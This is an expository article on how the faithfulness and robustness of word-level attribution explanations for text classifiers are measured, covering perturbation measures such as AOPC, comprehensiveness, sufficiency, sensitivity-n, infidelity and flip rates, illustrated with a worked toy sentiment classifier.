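# Measuring the robustness of word-level explanations of text classifiers

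## Word-level explanations and two ways to test them by perturbation

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "world" or "business" for a news story. Most current classifiers are neural networks with a hundred million or more learned parameters, and people cannot tell why a text got its label by reading those parameters. Feature attribution methods partly explain the label. Given a trained classifier and a text, such a method gives each word a number, called its attribution, for how much the word contributed to the classifier's output. Interfaces usually show these numbers as highlighting. Researchers call a method that produces them an explainer, and have proposed dozens of explainers over the past decade.

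Explainers often give different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna and co-workers compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order of importance and 0 no relation (cited in Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). Anyone who relies on an explanation therefore needs a way to judge its quality. One large family of measures does this by perturbing the input and recording what happens to the classifier's output or to the explanation.

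### What a classifier takes in and puts out

A neural classifier splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. A text of $n$ tokens enters the network as an $n \times d$ matrix, where $d$ is the length of one embedding (768 in BERT-base, a 2018 model that many of the older studies used). An experimenter can perturb either the text, by deleting or replacing a word, or the embedding, by changing its numbers. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026), for example, masks a token by setting its embedding to zeros. Smaller changes to the embedding are also possible, and they usually produce a vector that corresponds to no word.

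At the other end the network produces one raw score per label, also called a logit. The softmax function converts the raw scores $s_1, s_2, \dots$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$P(y_k \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x)}}$$

With two labels, only the difference $z$ between the raw scores matters, and the formula simplifies to $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The predicted label is the one with the highest probability. A classifier therefore produces a raw score, a probability and a label, and papers differ on which they explain. Sarpong and Commey define attribution on the raw score, while Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compute it on the probability in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*.

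Large language models such as Llama have no output reserved for each label, but companies still use them as classifiers. Zhang and colleagues put the text into a fixed prompt, take the model's probability for each label's name as the next token, and rescale these probabilities over the label set. When a label's name takes several tokens, they combine the token probabilities using the same rule throughout, such as summing the log-probabilities. The result has the same form as an older classifier's output, so the same explainers and tests apply.

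### How the main explainers work

Five explainers appear repeatedly in the studies that compare these measures. The definitions below follow *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022), and the two formulas come from *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017).

- The gradient method measures how fast the raw score changes as a word's embedding changes. The attribution is the length of the gradient vector, so it is never negative.
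- Integrated gradients follows a straight line from a baseline $\bar{x}$, usually all zeros, to the actual input $x$, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance covered: $a_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s(\tilde{x})}{\partial \tilde{x}_i}\, d\alpha$, with $\tilde{x} = \bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})$.
- LIME makes many variants of the text with some words missing, collects the classifier's output on each, and fits a linear regression to them. The coefficients are the attributions.
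- SHAP uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. A word's attribution is its average effect on the output when it joins a group of the other words, taken over all orders in which the words could join.
- Occlusion, or leave-one-out, takes out one word at a time and records the drop: $a_i = s(x) - s(x_{-i})$.

The gradient method and integrated gradients need access to the network's internals. LIME, SHAP and occlusion only need to submit texts and read the output, which is all that many commercial interfaces allow. Occlusion requires $n+1$ submissions for a text of $n$ words. Exact Shapley values require far more, since the words of a 20-word text have over a million subsets, so in practice SHAP software estimates them.

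Each method also depends on a choice that its users may never see. Integrated gradients needs a baseline, LIME needs a rule for which variants count as near the original, and SHAP needs a convention for what counts as the absence of a word. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and co-workers that no method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements, which makes some of the disagreement between explainers unavoidable. Two explainers can therefore give different numbers for the same text even if neither has a bug.

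### A classifier small enough to check by hand

A toy example makes the measures easier to follow. Take the text "superb moving film slow ending" and a classifier that treats each of the five words as a feature, worth 1 if the word is present and 0 if someone has removed it. The raw score for "positive" is a weighted sum plus a constant, the bias:

$$z = 2\,x_{\text{superb}} + 1\,x_{\text{moving}} + 0\,x_{\text{film}} - 0.5\,x_{\text{slow}} + 0\,x_{\text{ending}} - 0.4$$

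With all five words present, $z = 2 + 1 + 0 - 0.5 + 0 - 0.4 = 2.1$. The probability of "positive" is $\sigma(2.1) = 0.891$, which is above 0.5, so the label is "positive". With no words, only the bias remains, so $z = -0.4$, the probability of "positive" is 0.401, and the label is "negative".

The explanation of this prediction is the list of weights: 2 for "superb", 1 for "moving", 0 for "film", −0.5 for "slow" and 0 for "ending". Several methods support this choice. Occlusion gives "superb" $2.1 - 0.1 = 2$. Integrated gradients also gives it 2, because the slope is 2 at every point of a path of length 1. The Shapley value is 2 because adding "superb" raises the score by 2 whichever words are already there. A plain linear regression on variants of the text, as in LIME, recovers the same coefficient. Ancona and colleagues prove that occlusion, integrated gradients and three related methods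 all agree on a linear model. The plain gradient method, however, gives "slow" 0.5 instead of −0.5, because it uses the length of the gradient, which has no sign.

The effect of a small change in a feature can differ from the feature's contribution to the output. Ancona and colleagues use the example of a capital $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$ that grows from two investments, of 100,000 and 1,000 dollars. An extra dollar earns more in the smaller investment, but the larger one contributed 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars. In the toy classifier, the effect and the contribution are equal only because each present word has the value 1 and the baseline is 0.

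The weights are also exact only for the raw score. The probability drops from 0.891 to 0.525 without "superb", a loss of 0.366, and to 0.750 without "moving", a loss of 0.141. On the probability scale, "superb" therefore counts about 2.6 times as much as "moving", although its weight is only twice as large.

Real classifiers are sometimes close to this simple. When Ancona and colleagues trained a very shallow network on film reviews, all their attribution methods agreed almost perfectly, which suggests that each word's contribution did not depend on its context. The methods disagreed on the same reviews when the network was an LSTM, a recurrent network whose internal gates multiply signals together. Modern language models depend heavily on context, so the toy classifier can show how a measure works but little about how it behaves in practice.

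### Why nobody can look up the true reasons

The reasons for the toy classifier's prediction are visible, so we could grade any explanation against them. The owner of a large network can print every parameter and intermediate value, but an explainer is still needed to turn these into a list of which words mattered. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, still describes the decision process of language models as not directly observable. Researchers therefore judge explanations by indirect tests, each with its own assumptions.

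Asking people to judge the explanations does not solve this problem. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Human judges easily confuse the two. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Comparing the highlighted words with those marked by human annotators has the same defect. Annotators mark the words the model should use, but an explanation should be equally accurate when the model's prediction is wrong.

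Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the harm of unfaithful explanations with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation, because nothing about it gives the judge reason to doubt it. They also invent a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who used it would make better decisions, because highlighted punctuation would alert them to wrong answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. The case is artificial, but it seems enough to rule out user performance as a test of faithfulness.

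Published comparisons do mix plausibility with faithfulness. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that asked users whether they preferred LIME or TransSHAP, a version of SHAP for BERT-type models. Users slightly preferred LIME overall. That is evidence about plausibility, but it doesn't show which method described the classifier more accurately. Sun compared several forms of highlighting and found that those that agree more with human annotators can score worse on one common measure of faithfulness.

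Jacovi and Goldberg add that perfect faithfulness is probably unachievable. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will always be wrong about the model on some inputs, and a single counter-example shows very little. They ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is instead.

### Perturb the marked words, or perturb the text

Perturbation can test an explanation in two ways. The first is to change the words that the explanation marks as important and observe the prediction. If "superb" drives the toy classifier's output, removing it should lower the probability of "positive" considerably, while removing "film" should have no effect. The second is to change the text slightly, in a way that hardly affects the prediction, and observe the explanation. If replacing "film" with "movie" leaves the probability unchanged, the explanation should still rank "superb" as the most important word.

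*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the two kinds of test by the size of the perturbation. Tests that measure changes in the prediction use significant perturbations, large enough that the prediction should change, while tests that measure changes in the explanation use insignificant ones, small enough that neither the prediction nor the explanation should change. Size doesn't always separate the two, however, because one of the prediction tests looks for the smallest change to the marked words that flips the label.

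The two kinds of test also rest on different assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg trace removal tests to the assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. The toy classifier satisfies this exactly. In a real network, "not" and "bad" do not contribute independently, and Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse the assumption. Removing words may also leave text unlike anything the model saw in training. Tests of the explanation rest on the assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. This can also fail, because a classifier might give a lightly edited text the same label through different reasoning, in which case a faithful explanation should change.

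An explainer can do well on one kind of test and poorly on the other. Yeh and colleagues point out that an explainer which returns the same numbers for every text is perfectly stable but useless. Stability tests are therefore better for finding bad explanations than for confirming good ones. Tests that measure changes in the prediction easily catch the constant explainer, because its top-ranked words will often be ones the classifier ignores.

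In the literature, "perturbation-based" often refers to only one of these two tests, although both perturb the input. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) repeats a six-way classification of faithfulness tests in which removing words counts as perturbation-based evaluation, while checking whether the explanation stays the same counts as robustness evaluation.

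### One word, several measures

"Sensitivity" names three different quantities in this literature. Ancona and colleagues use sensitivity-$n$ for a match between the attributions of $n$ words and the change in score when those words are removed. *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2021) defines sensitivity as the smallest change to the embeddings of the marked words that flips the label. Yeh and colleagues define it as the largest change in the explanation within a small neighbourhood of the input. Low values are good under both of the last two definitions, but Yin and colleagues measure sensitivity by changes in the prediction, while Yeh and colleagues use changes in the explanation.

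"Flip rate" has two meanings. Zhou and Shah's decision flip rate is the share of texts whose label changes on removal of the top-ranked word. Zhang and colleagues' flip rate is the share of texts whose top-ranked word changes after a small edit, and the label may well stay where it was. From here on each measure has one name:

| Term in papers | What it measures | Name from here on |
|---|---|---|
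| sensitivity-n | whether the summed attributions of any $n$ words match the score change on removing those words | sensitivity-n |
| sensitivity | smallest change to the embeddings of chosen words that flips the label | minimal flipping perturbation |
| max-sensitivity | largest change in the explanation under a small change to the input | a measure of stability (low values mean high stability) |
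| decision flip rate, DF-MIT | share of texts whose label flips on removal of the top-ranked word | top-word flip test |
| DF-Frac, DFFOT | share of a text's words that must go, highest-ranked first, before the label flips | fraction to flip |
| flip rate | share of texts whose top-ranked word changes after a small edit | top-word change rate |

Some papers use these terms differently. Sensitivity is also the name of an axiom, which Sarpong and Commey state as follows: any feature that changes the prediction must receive a nonzero attribution. "Adversarial sensitivity", in the 2024 paper of that name, is a desirable property, meaning that the explanation should change when a subtle edit fools the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports flip rates for pairs of neighbouring tokens, which measure how often their order of importance switches between slightly different versions of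 a model on the same text. For "extremely" and "poor" the rate was 50%, so either word was equally likely to rank higher.

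## Measuring how far the score moves when words are removed

Removing "superb" from the toy review leaves the label "positive" but lowers its probability from fairly high to 0.525, which is close to even. A test based only on the label gives "superb" the same result as "film", whose removal changes nothing. A score-difference measure gives 0.366 for "superb" and 0 for "film".

That example shows most of the advantages of score differences. They capture partial effects because they use the classifier's whole output, while a label test uses only one bit of it. They also need no threshold. Whether removing a word pushes the probability below 0.5 depends heavily on the other words in the text. If the toy review had contained a second "moving", its probability would have stayed further above 0.5 without "superb", although "superb" would have contributed exactly as much to the raw score.

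The experimenter also has to choose whether to track the raw score or the probability. Suppose a classifier gives a text a raw score of 8, and removing one word lowers it to 6. The probability only falls from 0.9997 to 0.9975. Most of the measures below use the probability, so when the classifier is very confident, they can show almost no change after the removal of a word that contributed a lot to the raw score.

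### From image regions to words

The usual way to turn such drops into a single number came from image classification. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, wanted to compare heatmaps, which colour each part of a picture by its attribution. Their procedure destroys the parts of the picture one after another, starting with the highest attribution, and runs the classifier again after each step. Write $x^{(k)}$ for the input after $k$ removals and $f$ for the score of the class that the model originally predicted. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) after $K$ removals is the average drop:

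$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right]$$

Samek and colleagues then average this over all the test images. The name refers to a plot of the score against the number of removals. If the heatmap ranks the important parts first, the curve falls steeply, and the area between it and the starting level is large.

Removing part of an image means replacing its pixels with other values. Samek and colleagues filled each region of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. They chose random values because they wanted a region to count as relevant only if destroying its content in arbitrary ways lowers the score. They stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image, because they were not interested in the order of the irrelevant regions. They also compared every heatmap with a random ordering of the regions.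 On one of their three image collections, heatmaps made from gradients scored below the random order.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Words are mechanically easier to remove than pixels, but the remaining text may be unnatural. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought removal tests for text into a common benchmark. It collects seven datasets in which people have marked the rationale for each answer, meaning the snippets of text that support it. Some of its measures test plausibility by comparing a model's rationale with the human one. Others test faithfulness by perturbing the text according to the model's rationale, without using the human marks.

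They use two measures for this. Let $S$ be the set of words in the rationale, $x_{-S}$ the text without those words, and $x_S$ the text with only those words. In the form given by Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, the measures are:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{-S}) \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_S)$$

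Here $f$ is the probability the model assigns to the label it predicted for the full text. The experimenter tracks that label even if removing words makes another label more probable. Higher comprehensiveness scores are better, as are lower sufficiency scores. The name "sufficiency" is awkward because a low score means the rationale is sufficient.

Shanklin and colleagues point out that a rationale can be read as a claim that the prediction depends on these words, or as a claim that these words are enough to support the prediction. Two measures are therefore needed, comprehensiveness for the first claim and sufficiency for the second. When words interact, one claim can be true and the other false. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a text contains "superb" or "brilliant" and 0 otherwise. For the text "superb brilliant film", the rationale "superb" has a perfect sufficiency of 0, because the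 output is still 1 when only that word remains. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, which is very poor, because "brilliant" keeps the output at 1 after "superb" is removed. Only a rationale with both words has a comprehensiveness of 1.

The opposite happens when two words work only together. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for "not bad" only if both words are present. The incomplete rationale "not" has a comprehensiveness of 1, since removing that word lowers the output to 0. Its sufficiency is also 1, the worst possible value, which shows that something is missing. It makes sense to report both measures, because comprehensiveness detects the omission of a redundant word and sufficiency that of a word's necessary partner.

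DeYoung and colleagues called the measurement of faithfulness an open question and did not claim to have found the best measures. They preferred to call the benchmark's leaderboard a "results board" because they did not want any one measure to decide which model was best. Later papers have often treated the two scores as more settled than DeYoung and colleagues did.

### Which steps go into the average

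An explainer such as LIME returns a number for each word and not a set of words, so somebody has to decide how many of the top words count as the rationale. The usual answer is to try several sizes and average the results, but papers differ on which sizes. DeYoung and colleagues, as Shanklin and colleagues describe their procedure, average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. Zhou and Shah average over every possible size, from no words to all $N$ of them:

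$$\text{comp} = \frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{k=0}^{N}\left[f(x) - f(x_{-S_k})\right] \qquad \text{suff} = \frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{k=0}^{N}\left[f(x) - f(x_{S_k})\right]$$

where $S_k$ contains the $k$ highest-ranked words. This version of comprehensiveness is AOPC carried on until no words remain.

The toy classifier illustrates which values go into these averages. Its explanation ranks the words "superb", "moving", "film", "ending", "slow", with "film" and "ending" tied at zero. The table shows how the probability of "positive" changes as words are removed in that order, and as they are added in that order to an empty text.

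| $k$ | Word added to the set | Probability with the set removed | Drop | Probability with only the set kept | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 0.891 | 0 | 0.401 | 0.490 |
| 1 | superb | 0.525 | 0.366 | 0.832 | 0.059 |
| 2 | moving | 0.289 | 0.602 | 0.931 | −0.040 |
| 3 | film | 0.289 | 0.602 | 0.931 | −0.040 |
| 4 | ending | 0.289 | 0.602 | 0.931 | −0.040 |
| 5 | slow | 0.401 | 0.490 | 0.891 | 0 |
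| | Average | | 0.44 | | 0.07 |

The removal curve reaches its lowest point after two words and rises at the end, because "slow" counts against the label "positive" and removing it raises the score. Some of the sufficiency drops are negative for the same reason. For example, "superb moving" without "slow" scores as more positive than the full review.

These averages depend little on the exact order of the top-ranked words. If an explanation ranked "moving" ahead of "superb", comprehensiveness would fall only from 0.44 to 0.41, because just one of the six steps would change.

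The empty text also has a large effect on the score. Its probability is the same whatever the explanation, so it adds the same constant to every explanation's score. In the toy case the constant is 0.490 divided by 6, or 0.08, and without it the sufficiency score would be −0.01 instead of 0.07. The constant does not affect comparisons between explanations of the same prediction, but it makes the absolute score hard to interpret.

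A ranking's sufficiency, averaged over every size, equals the average comprehensiveness of the same ranking reversed, because keeping the top two words of a five-word text is the same as removing the bottom three. A random ranking should therefore get about the same score on both. Zhou and Shah scored random explanations of a RoBERTa model (a close relative of BERT) on film-review sentences averaging 19 words, and got a comprehensiveness of 0.218 and a sufficiency of 0.212. Since an uninformative explanation scores well above 0 on comprehensiveness, a figure such as 0.3 means little without a random baseline from the same model and texts.

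Averaging over percentages puts more weight on the top of the ranking than averaging over every word. Suppose five words in a 500-word review produce the whole prediction, and one explanation ranks them 1st to 5th while another ranks them 21st to 25th. With an average over every word, the second explanation's score is lower by only 4% of the total drop, because its curve is the same as the first's but 20 steps late. With the five percentages, the explanations differ at the 1% step, where all the important words have been removed under the first and none under the second. This lowers the second's score by 20% of the total drop. If people will only look at the top few highlighted words, the percentages seem the better choice.

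But these percentages work badly on short texts. The average text length in ERASER's datasets ranges from 16 tokens, for pairs of sentences, to 4,761, for articles about clinical trials. One per cent of an average clinical-trial article is about 48 tokens, compared with a sixth of a token for an average sentence pair. In the toy review, the five percentages come to 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2.5 words. Rounding up gives a comprehensiveness of 0.41 and rounding down gives 0.19, for the same explanation of the same prediction. Two papers can therefore report very different scores if their software rounds differently.

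The number of steps can also change an AOPC score. *Convolutional Neural Network Interpretability with General Pattern Theory* (2021) plots AOPC against the number of removals and reports that it typically rises for the first 10 to 20 steps and then declines. The paper attributes the decline to less important pixels, which leave smaller gaps that dilute the large early ones when the total is divided by the number of steps. This cannot be the whole explanation if each gap compares the current score with the original one, as in the formula above, because removing an irrelevant pixel then leaves the gap unchanged. The average can decline only if the score recovers during removal, as the toy probability does when "slow" disappears, and by enough to bring the latest gap below the average so far. Whatever the cause, researchers who stop at different points get different numbers, so it helps to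 publish the whole curve.

### Testing the sizes of attributions

A limitation of AOPC, comprehensiveness and sufficiency is that they depend only on the order of the attributions, since the order alone determines which words each step removes. Zhou and Shah show this for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. An explanation that gave "superb" 200 and "moving" 1 would get the same scores as the correct one, which gives them 2 and 1, but its highlighting would give a reader a very different idea of how much "moving" mattered.

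A puzzle about removal curves led Ancona and colleagues to consider the sizes of attributions. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and deleted pixels one at a time, first in the order given by occlusion and then in the order given by integrated gradients. The occlusion order changed the output faster at first, but the integrated gradients order had the larger effect after about 20 pixels, so an experimenter could make either method look better by choosing how many pixels to delete.

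Their interpretation was that the two explainers are good at different things. Occlusion measures what each pixel does by itself, while integrated gradients does better at capturing what many pixels do together. To test this systematically, they proposed a property that involves sets of different sizes. An explanation satisfies sensitivity-$n$ if, for every set $S$ of exactly $n$ features,

$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i = f(x) - f(x_{-S})$$

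The attributions of any $n$ words must add up to the change in score when those words are removed. When $n = 1$, this is the definition of occlusion, so occlusion always satisfies it. When $n = N$, the only possible set is the whole text, so the attributions must add up to the difference in score between the full text and the empty text. Integrated gradients satisfies this last condition by construction.

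The toy explanation satisfies sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$ if the score is the raw score. For example, the attributions of "superb" and "slow" are 2 and −0.5, which add up to 1.5, and removing both words lowers the raw score by the same amount, from 2.1 to 0.6. The same holds for any other set of words because the raw score is a sum. The property fails on the probability scale even for single words, since "superb" has an attribution of 2 but removing it lowers the probability by only 0.366.

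Nobody can check every set in a realistic text. A 200-word review has about 2.5 billion sets of five words. Exact equality would also be too much to expect from a neural network. In practice, Ancona and colleagues draw 100 random sets for each $n$ and compute the Pearson correlation between the two sides of the equation:

$$r_n = \operatorname{corr}_{|S|=n}\left(\sum_{i\in S} a_i,\;\; f(x) - f(x_{-S})\right)$$

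They repeat this for values of $n$ from 1 to about 80% of the features and average over about a thousand inputs. Other papers call this quantity "faithfulness correlation", which Shanklin and colleagues trace to a 2020 paper by Bhatt and co-workers.

A high correlation is much easier to achieve than the exact property. For the toy classifier's probabilities and $n = 1$, the correlation between the attributions (2, 1, 0, −0.5, 0) and the drops (0.366, 0.141, 0, −0.040, 0) is about 0.99, even though the numbers themselves are far apart. It stays above 0.98 for $n$ from 2 to 4. The softmax function makes the relation between attributions and drops slightly nonlinear, but this barely lowers the correlation.

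This tolerance also lets some errors go undetected. A correlation does not change if we multiply one of its two variables by a positive constant or add a constant to it. Because every set contains the same number of words, adding 1 to each attribution adds $n$ to every sum, which leaves $r_n$ the same. Doubling the toy attributions and adding 1 gives (5, 3, 1, 0, 1). These numbers get the same correlations as the correct ones, although "film" now appears to support the label and "slow" no longer appears to oppose it. The practical version of sensitivity-$n$ therefore tests whether the gaps between attributions are in the right proportions, which is more than comprehensiveness tests, but it does not test the attributions' actual sizes.

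A high correlation at one value of $n$ does not show that explainers can correctly identify features that count against the label, though Ancona and colleagues take correlations close to 1 as evidence of this. The toy example keeps its correlation even after losing its only negative number. The removal test that Ancona and colleagues ran on the digits is better evidence, because deleting pixels with negative attributions raised the output.

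### Why one number per word is not enough

Ancona and colleagues prove that occlusion, integrated gradients and three related methods all satisfy sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$ if and only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task. The "if" direction follows because, on a linear model, each method gives a word its weight times its value, and removing a set of words subtracts exactly those words' terms from the score.

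The other half of the argument goes roughly as follows. If the model is not linear, then for some pair of words, removing both changes the score by a different amount than the sum of the changes from removing each alone. Sensitivity-1 requires each word's attribution to equal the drop in score from removing that word alone, and Sensitivity-2 requires the two attributions to add up to the drop from removing both. No explainer can meet both requirements for such a pair. This half of the argument assumes only one thing about the explainer, that it assigns one number to each word, so it applies to LIME and SHAP too.

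The classifier that looks for "superb" or "brilliant" makes the contradiction easy to see. Call the two words $x_1$ and $x_2$. With both present the output is 1, and with either one present it is still 1. Only with both absent is it 0. Sensitivity-1 therefore requires

$$a_1 = 1 - 1 = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad a_2 = 1 - 1 = 0$$

while sensitivity-2 requires

$$a_1 + a_2 = 1 - 0 = 1$$

No pair of numbers satisfies all three equations. Occlusion gives each word 0, which matches the effect of removing either word alone but not of removing both. The Shapley value gives each word ½, because a word raises the output by 1 when it is added first and by nothing when it is added second. These values add up to the effect of removing both words, but don't match the single removals. Both results are correct, since occlusion measures how much the output would change without "superb", while the Shapley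 value measures how much of the output of 1 is attributed to it.

When three words are redundant, such as "superb", "brilliant" and "wonderful", removing any one or two of them does not change the score. Attributions of 0 then satisfy sensitivity-1 and sensitivity-2, and the contradiction appears only at $n = 3$. The published proof is limited to conflicting pairs, so strictly it does not cover this case, but its conclusion still holds because sensitivity-$n$ must fail for some $n$. Film reviews often repeat the same judgement several times, so a test that stops at small $n$ could easily miss this kind of redundancy.

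The correlation version can be misleading or undefined on such a classifier. If we add the irrelevant word "film" back to the text and take $n = 2$, removing "superb" and "brilliant" together lowers the classifier's score by 1, while removing either of them with "film" leaves it unchanged. The Shapley values for the three sets add up to 1, ½ and ½. Their correlation with the actual drops (1, 0, 0) is exactly 1, even though two of the three sums are wrong. For occlusion, the correlation is undefined because all its sums are 0 and a correlation needs both variables to vary. At $n = 1$ every drop is 0, so the correlation is undefined for every explainer. Software has to exclude these cases or assign them a value, and the choice affects the reported average.

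Words that affect the score only in combination create the opposite problem. Shanklin and colleagues give an example from credit scoring. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to the score for refusal when they occur together, but nothing separately. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley value credits each of the two interacting factors with 2, so a letter with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

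Occlusion would identify the two interacting factors and give each an attribution of 4. These add up to 8, but the joint effect is 4, so an applicant might wrongly expect the benefit twice. Sensitivity-$n$ can show that attributions fail to match the model at some set size, but which set size the explanation should match depends on what people will use the explanation for.

### What the test found on film reviews

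Ancona and colleagues tried sensitivity-$n$ on text with two small sentiment classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews, removing a word by setting its embedding to zeros. One classifier was a network with a single hidden layer of 250 units, and the other was an LSTM with 64 units. Both used the 5,000 most frequent words and reviews of up to 500 words, and both classified 87.3% of the test reviews correctly.

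On the shallow network, where the explainers agreed, the correlation was at its maximum for almost every $n$, as the theorem predicts for a nearly linear model. The LSTM was just as accurate but did not show this pattern. We therefore cannot tell from a classifier's accuracy whether its explanations will pass the test at large $n$.

On the LSTM, the worst results came from DeepLIFT, a faster method that approximates integrated gradients well on most of the networks in the study. The approximation fails at an LSTM's multiplying gates, and DeepLIFT's attributions then no longer add up to the total change in score. Ancona and colleagues advise against using that version of DeepLIFT on such networks. This is probably the most useful kind of result that sensitivity-$n$ can give someone choosing an explainer, because it connects a poor score to a specific defect of the method.

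In all their experiments, on both images and text, the correlation for occlusion was highest at $n = 1$ and fell steadily as $n$ grew. This fits their interpretation of the digit experiment. They recommend occlusion for finding the few most important features, and integrated gradients or related methods when the joint effect of many features matters more.

Random sets also work less well on long texts. If five words in a 500-word review determine the prediction, a random set of ten words has only about a one in ten chance of including any of them. About 90 of the 100 sets would then show almost no change in score, and the correlation would depend on the remaining ten or so. Averaging over a thousand reviews reduces this noise, but the correlation for any single explanation could be quite unreliable.

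These networks are tiny by current standards, but the theorem also applies to today's language models. The more the words interact, the less closely any list of one number per word can match the change in score for every removal.

### Infidelity

A related measure avoids the correlation and penalises the error directly. Yeh and colleagues proposed it in their 2019 paper under the name infidelity. Let $I$ be a random perturbation that the experimenter subtracts from the input. The attributions predict that the score will change by $a^\top I$, the sum of each attribution times the size of the change in its feature. Infidelity is the average squared difference between this prediction and the real change:

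$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(a^\top I - \left[f(x) - f(x - I)\right]\right)^2\right]$$

Lower infidelity is better, and 0 means that the attributions predict every change perfectly. If the perturbations remove one word at a time, $a^\top I$ is the attribution of that word, and occlusion gets 0 by definition. If they remove random sets of $n$ words, an infidelity of 0 is equivalent to sensitivity-$n$. The perturbations can also be small random changes to an embedding, which makes the measure more flexible than a removal test but also means that the result depends on the choice of perturbations.

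Because infidelity uses the squared error, it depends on the units of the score. The toy attributions have an infidelity of 0 on the raw score but 0.72 on the probability, with single-word removals. Multiplying all the attributions by 0.17 reduces the latter to 0.0007, although the explanation still ranks the words identically and highlights them in the same proportions. The correlation for $n = 1$ is 0.99 before and after. An explainer can therefore look poor on infidelity just because it computed attributions on the raw score and the evaluator tested them on the probability.

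Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* that the size of an infidelity score depends on the scale of the model's output and the strength of the perturbation, so it is most useful for comparing explainers in the same set-up. They applied infidelity, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a normalised form of AOPC to six language models with between 137 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Because these models generated text rather than assigning labels, the score had to come from the probability of a fixed response to the prompt, but the formulas needed no other change. The study used only seven prompts, too few to show much about which explainer is best, but it shows that researchers still use these measures on models quite unlike the classifiers they were designed for.

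## Counting the removals needed to flip the label

Score-difference measures track changes in a classifier's probability, but people who use a classifier usually act on its label. A spam filter, for example, delivers or hides a message depending on the label, so a drop in probability that leaves the label unchanged doesn't affect the outcome. Some researchers therefore count how many words they have to remove before the label flips.

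A result such as "four words had to be removed" makes sense to a reader who knows nothing about probabilities. The test doesn't need probabilities, so it works on commercial classifiers that return only a label. It also avoids the choice between raw scores and probabilities, because the softmax function never changes which label has the highest score, and the label therefore flips after the same removal on both scales.

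### The two measures

Let $g(x)$ be the label the classifier predicts for a text $x$ of $n$ words, and let $x_{-S_k}$ be the text without its $k$ highest-ranked words. The notation $\mathbb{1}[\dots]$ means 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For one text, the two measures are

$$\text{top-word flip} = \mathbb{1}\left[g(x_{-S_1}) \neq g(x)\right] \qquad \text{fraction to flip} = \frac{1}{n}\min\left\{k : g(x_{-S_k}) \neq g(x)\right\}$$

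Researchers average both measures over a collection of texts. A higher result is better on the top-word flip test, while a lower fraction to flip is better because a good ranking puts the words the label depends on at the top. If the label never flips, Zhou and Shah set the fraction to 1.

In the toy review, removing "superb" leaves the label "positive", so the top-word flip is 0. Removing "moving" as well lowers the probability to 0.289 and flips the label. The fraction to flip is therefore 2 out of 5, or 0.4.

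### Nguyen's switching point

Papers credit these measures to different sources. Nguyen (2018) used the fraction to flip in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, under the name "switching point". But Zhou and Shah credit it to a 2019 paper, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) credits both measures to a 2021 paper.

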